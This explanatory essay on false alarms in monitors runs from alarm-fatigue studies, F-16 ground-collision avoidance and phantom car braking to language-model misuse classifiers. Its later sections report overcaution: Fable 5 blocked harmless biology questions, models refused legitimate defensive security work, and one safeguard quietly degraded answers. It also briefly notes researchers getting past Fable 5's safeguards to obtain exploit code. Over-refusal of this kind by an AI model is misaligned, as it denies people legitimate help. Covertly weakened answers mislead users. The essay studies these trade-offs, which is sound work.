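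False alarms may also damage trust more than misses do. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a target while an imperfect alarm helped them watch a second system. When the alarm often missed problems, the students became less willing to trust its silence. Frequent false alarms also had this effect, but they made the students less willing to act on the alarm as well, and they harmed overall performance more.

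But the effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for it in records of 495 alerts warning US air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

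This result is consistent with the laboratory findings because controllers can check an alert against their own radar display, so they can ignore false alerts without ignoring true ones. A nurse in another room has much less information for checking an alarm. A 45% share of false alarms is also low by hospital standards. The share of false alarms may matter less when people have a quick, independent way to check each alarm.

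### How an ignored alarm becomes a miss

If a monitor catches a share r of failures in time, and people act in time on a share a of those correct alarms, then

recall in use = r·a.

A sound monitor has r = 1, so its recall in use is a. If staff act on only 70% of its correct alarms, 30% of failures still get through. An unsound monitor with 95% recall lets only about 10% of failures through if it raises so few false alarms that staff act on 95% of its correct ones. The first monitor's proof of soundness remains valid, but it assumes that the fallback works, and here the fallback is staff who don't act on 30% of correct alarms.

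Making a monitor more sensitive can therefore increase the number of failures that nobody stops. Suppose the people who receive the 500 alarms behave like the volunteers who matched their responses to the share of true alarms. Only 1.8% of the alarms are correct, so they answer a random 1.8% of them, and recall in use is 0.9 × 0.018, or about 1.6%. If the monitor raises only its top 100 alarms, its own recall drops from 90% to 80%, but 8% of its alarms are correct. Recall in use rises to 0.8 × 0.08, or 6.4%, about four times as high. Real operators usually do better because they can tell some true alarms from false ones and know how serious a miss would be.

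Switching a monitor off, unlike ignoring some of its alarms, spares the operator all later false alarms but also removes every later correct one. The operator may forget to switch the monitor back on.

### Why the F-16 system puts nuisance before crashes

The developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulled the unconscious student's F-16 out of its dive, designed it with this danger in mind. Hobbs and colleagues list its main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last proved critical to the system's acceptance.

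One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This is one person's prediction, not a measured effect, but simple arithmetic shows why the designers took the risk seriously. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. A more sensitive version might prevent all of them while it was on. But it would save fewer lives than the existing version if its extra false alarms led pilots to switch it off on more than 2% of the flights that would otherwise end in such a death.

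Several requirements limit when the system may act. It must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when flying close to the ground or to another aircraft is normal. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

Pilots can also choose between two levels of protection. The normal mode uses safety buffers that suit most flights, and a second mode has smaller buffers for flying very low. The second mode gives less protection, but without it, a pilot flying very low might turn the system off and have none.

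Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, a count that dates from 2024 or earlier. The system targets crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground, which had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. However, Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent and the false alarms it raised. Some of these pilots might also have survived without it. Still, the record shows that a system can save many lives even though its designers gave priority to avoiding false alarms.

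### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking acts without waiting for the driver, so a false alarm makes the car brake. A vehicle following too closely may then hit it from behind.

By April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had received 1,294 complaints that Honda CR-Vs and Accords had braked for no reason. Including reports from Honda and other sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had told them the system was working normally. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reports that the investigation covered nearly 3 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a separate investigation of two other Honda models.

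In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles because their emergency braking could start earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) attributes the problem to camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, with four alleged injuries. The fixed rule for the braking car creates the same danger when a lorry is following. Hyundai's remedy is new software that brakes closer to when drivers expect it to, much as the F-16 developers based their limit on when pilots chose to pull up.

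Another investigation concerned Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance systems. These control speed in normal driving and are separate from emergency braking, but needless braking by either endangers the car behind in the same way. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. This implies a deceleration between about 1.5 m/s², which is moderate braking, and about 9 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

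| Cars investigated or recalled | Number of cars | Reports | Reports per 100,000 cars | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 (complaints to NHTSA only) | About 43 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 161 | 3 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 89 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 3,727 | 0 |

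The systems can't be ranked by these figures, which depend heavily on who collected the reports. Tesla received 25,731 reports, while NHTSA received 1,182 about the same cars. Publicity also affects the counts, and complaints about Tesla coincided with news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Crashes are probably overrepresented, since a driver is more likely to report needless braking that led to a collision. The counts also leave out the crashes that emergency braking prevented, so they don't show whether a less sensitive setting would be safer overall.

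Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking before the car stopped, which may partly explain the lack of reported crashes. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

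Courts have not settled how much needless braking makes a system defective. Honda argued at a 2026 trial that emergency braking can prevent crashes without being perfect, and that occasional errors do not make it legally defective. On 31 March the jury rejected the owners' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under a California consumer law, according to the Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

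Other claims have survived early challenges. *Honda Must Face Lawsuit Over Alleged Brake Defects* (Field, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal judge in California let part of another case against Honda proceed, partly because drivers who leased their cars had not had full access to the manual. Law360's *Hyundai Must Face Trimmed Claims On Braking System* reports that in September 2026 another ruling in California dismissed unfair-competition claims over the Hyundai Tucson's emergency braking but kept claims of fraud, breach of warranty and unjust enrichment. Neither ruling decided whether the brakes were defective.

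Drivers have also gone to court outside the United States. In Australia, 10,000 Tesla drivers accuse the company of misleading them about needless braking, among other things. The two sides were still exchanging documents in May 2026 (Kaye, 2026, *Australian judge criticises Tesla for ‘gobsmacking’ slow progress in class action lawsuit*). In France, eleven drivers have filed a complaint about cars that suddenly braked, one of them at 100 km/h on a motorway. The French transport ministry is investigating whether software or sensors were at fault (Topalidou, 2026, *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*).

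## What false alarms cost users and providers of language models

A needless pull-up in an F-16 is over in seconds, but the harm from wrongly flagging a request to a language model depends on the fallback, which can be anything from a short pause to a suspended account. Providers also handle so much traffic that even a low false alarm rate affects many exchanges. For example, a monitor that wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges would stop 50,000 out of 100 million.

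### What each fallback costs

The table shows how much time 50,000 false alarms would waste under five fallbacks. The time lost per alarm is a rough assumption in each case.

| Fallback | Assumed loss per false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the answer for a second check | 5 seconds of waiting | 69 hours |
| Switching to a weaker model | 10 minutes of extra work in one case in ten | 830 hours |
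| Review by a person | 3 minutes of staff time | 2,500 hours, plus the user's wait |
| Refusal | 10 minutes to rephrase the request or find help elsewhere | 8,300 hours |
| Suspending the account | One working day of 8 hours | 400,000 hours |

An automated program often can't rephrase a refused request the way a person can. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that protein-design software runs structure prediction, sequence design and simulation in a chain, so a refusal at any step ends the whole run.

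Sending blocked questions to a weaker model avoids much of this loss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 55.56% when every refusal counted as a wrong answer, and 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. The weaker model therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of all the questions.

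Opus, the weaker model, helps less with long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6% when Opus took over. These rates come from different sets of tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's apps switch models automatically and notify the user. Software that calls the model directly receives a refusal with a reason code by default, and its developer has to set up the fallback.

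Human review takes time and some of users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. This reduces privacy even for users whose requests never raise an alarm. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained its private questions.

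People with unusual work are at particular risk of suspension. If a provider suspends any account after three alarms, a user whose harmless requests raise an alarm 0.05% of the time can expect to send 6,000 requests before losing the account, while a virologist whose harmless requests raise one 10% of the time can expect to send 30.

The choice of fallback also affects how sensitive the monitor should be. Under the cost rule for alarms, if each false alarm does a tenth as much harm, the monitor should raise the alarm at about a tenth of the probability. This may be one reason Anthropic accepted a higher rate of fallbacks for Fable 5 than of refusals by its weapons classifiers.

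### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same underlying model also runs as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. At launch, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

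Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifiers blocked almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch met a swift backlash from researchers. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery while sending questions about biology to an older one.

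Another safeguard, aimed at people building rival frontier models, was originally hidden from users. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the first version of the system card, which said the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model. After a false alarm, the user would have received a worse answer and had no reason to report it or try another model.

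Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, it would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the fallback to an Opus model.

The next day, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

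Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the miss probably helped attackers little. It still caused serious problems for Anthropic's customers. After an episode like this, a provider has reason to accept more false alarms even where a miss would do little direct harm. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

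In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork reached Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

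Better classifiers do not necessarily reduce false alarms over time, because each miss is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was better in that area. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the system still sends many cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models.

### Who receives the false alarms

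A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for some users, as with Anthropic's weapons probe. If biology made up 4% of sessions, every biology session could trigger a fallback and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, reports a small test from June 2026 that used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

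The rates are rough because there were so few questions. With 15 out of 15 blocked, the true rate for such questions was at least 82%, at 95% confidence. The difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

Published rates for Fable 5 around its launch range from 0.01% to nearly 100%, depending on the requests and on what counts as an alarm:

| Measured by | What was counted | Rate |
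|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects refused, direct access | 0.01% |
| Anthropic | The same on its Claude.ai website | 0.49% |
| Anthropic | Sessions with a fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, a testing company | Tasks in its general index that fell back to Opus | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks refused | About 35% |
| The anonymous test | Harmless questions blocked | 36% |
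| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic measured its two lowest refusal rates with the switch to Opus active, so a harmless request that Opus answered probably did not count as a refusal. These rates show how often users got no help, but not how often they got less help than Fable 5 could have given.

Security specialists have a problem similar to that of biologists, because they use the same words as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in a US competition. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for requests to help strengthen a system against attack, 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, and zero for requests to read logs. These refusals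 came from the models' own training, not from a separate monitor, and newer models may behave differently.

The evidence is more encouraging for safety researchers. Anthropic tested its models on requests for coding help that clearly applied to AI safety. Mythos 5 refused fewer of them than any earlier Anthropic model, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more than Mythos 5. But single requests with an obvious purpose are an easy test, and a researcher studying how attacks work may look much more like an attacker.

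Providers differ widely in how often their models refuse requests. In May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 requests about protein design. Each group of three requests set the same task for proteins of increasing biological risk. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In chemistry, *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including harmless requests, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

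A model can reach a high refusal rate by refusing harmless requests along with risky ones, so Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 95% of both has a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions did, and it was no better at detecting risky requests.

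### Alarms that nobody can score

All these measurements rely on someone deciding which requests are harmless. In biology, even an expert who has read the whole exchange may be unable to decide. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A person planning a weapon can present the work as research of this kind. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said it could not always tell legitimate biological research from harmful research.

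Suppose reviewers examine 100 alarms and judge 20 to be clearly harmful, 30 clearly harmless and 50 impossible to classify. The share of false alarms is then between 30% and 80%. Reviewing another 10,000 alarms would reduce the sampling error but leave this range almost as wide.

A provider can lower its false-alarm rate by changing what counts as a false alarm. In its description of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic counts an alarm as a false positive if it concerns a use that the classifier is "not intended to block". The biology classifier is meant to block research that could serve either good or bad purposes, so a vaccine researcher's blocked request may count as a correct alarm even though no harm would have followed. Under this definition, a provider could lower its rate by adding to the list of uses it intends to block, without helping any users.

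The scores in *RefusalBench* have a related weakness, because it assigns risk levels by target protein rather than by the user's purpose. One request in the riskiest group is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might be the starting point for an antidote, but a model still improves its J by refusing the request.

### Access for verified users

When a request doesn't reveal the user's purpose, a provider can check who the user is. A claim of authorisation in the prompt is weak evidence, since an attacker can type it too. In the competition data, models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have made refusal more likely.

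Checking identity outside the conversation is more useful because harmful requests should be much rarer among vetted users. The same classifier score then implies a lower probability of harm, so the provider can raise the threshold or remove the filter for these users.

Anthropic first gave a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters. It planned to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. Giving each group only the capabilities its work requires limits what a dishonest participant could do.

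Setting up such a scheme takes time. By August, two months after the launch, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants in the life sciences, while other professional biologists still had to use Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams. The security programme covers several models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

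OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Verification replaces some of the burden of false alarms with the work of applying. A large drug company can assign someone to apply, but a student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Verification also creates a new way to miss an attack, because anyone who steals a vetted account can use the model without the filters.

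### Whether stricter filters make people safer

The argument for accepting many false alarms is that a miss could be far worse. If a provider considers one miss as harmful as ten million false alarms, it should stop any request with more than about a one-in-ten-million chance of causing that harm. Anthropic argues this way about biology, where it believes misuse of Fable 5 could be catastrophic.

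Anthropic's tests support the claim that an unfiltered model would give attackers new capabilities. In a test on known Firefox vulnerabilities, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. But legitimate security researchers lose those same capabilities when a filter sends their requests to Opus.

The argument is much weaker for a question about giraffes, which carries no risk of catastrophe. Blocking it made sense only because the classifier could not yet distinguish such questions from dangerous ones, and the alternative was to delay the model's release.

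Campbell and colleagues argue that blocking defenders can reduce safety. Attackers can choose models without safeguards or train a model not to refuse, while defenders often have to use the products their organisations approve. Suppose a filter prevents 10 attacks but also blocks 1,000 defensive tasks. If each task had a 2% chance of preventing an equally serious attack, blocking them all would allow 20 attacks on average, and the filter would do more harm than good. If the chance were 0.5%, blocking them would allow 5 on average, and the filter would be worth having.

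Refusal rates alone are not enough to judge which side is closer to the truth. The critics' argument is strongest for routine security work that weaker models can already do, such as finding the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Blocking that work does little to stop attackers, because they can use another model. The argument is weaker where only the newest model can help and a single success could kill many people.

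A pilot who loses trust in a collision-avoidance system and turns it off gives up protection, whereas a chatbot's misuse filter mainly protects other people from its user. Someone with harmful plans already has a reason to look for a model with weaker filters, and false alarms give honest users a reason to do the same. The provider then loses customers, and legitimate work moves to systems that may have fewer safeguards of other kinds.

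Inadequate filters can also keep a model from the public altogether. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, it had instead released Fable 5 early with nearly all biology topics blocked. Like a monitor that always raises the alarm, a pause prevents public misuse of a new model but also stops every harmless use by the public.
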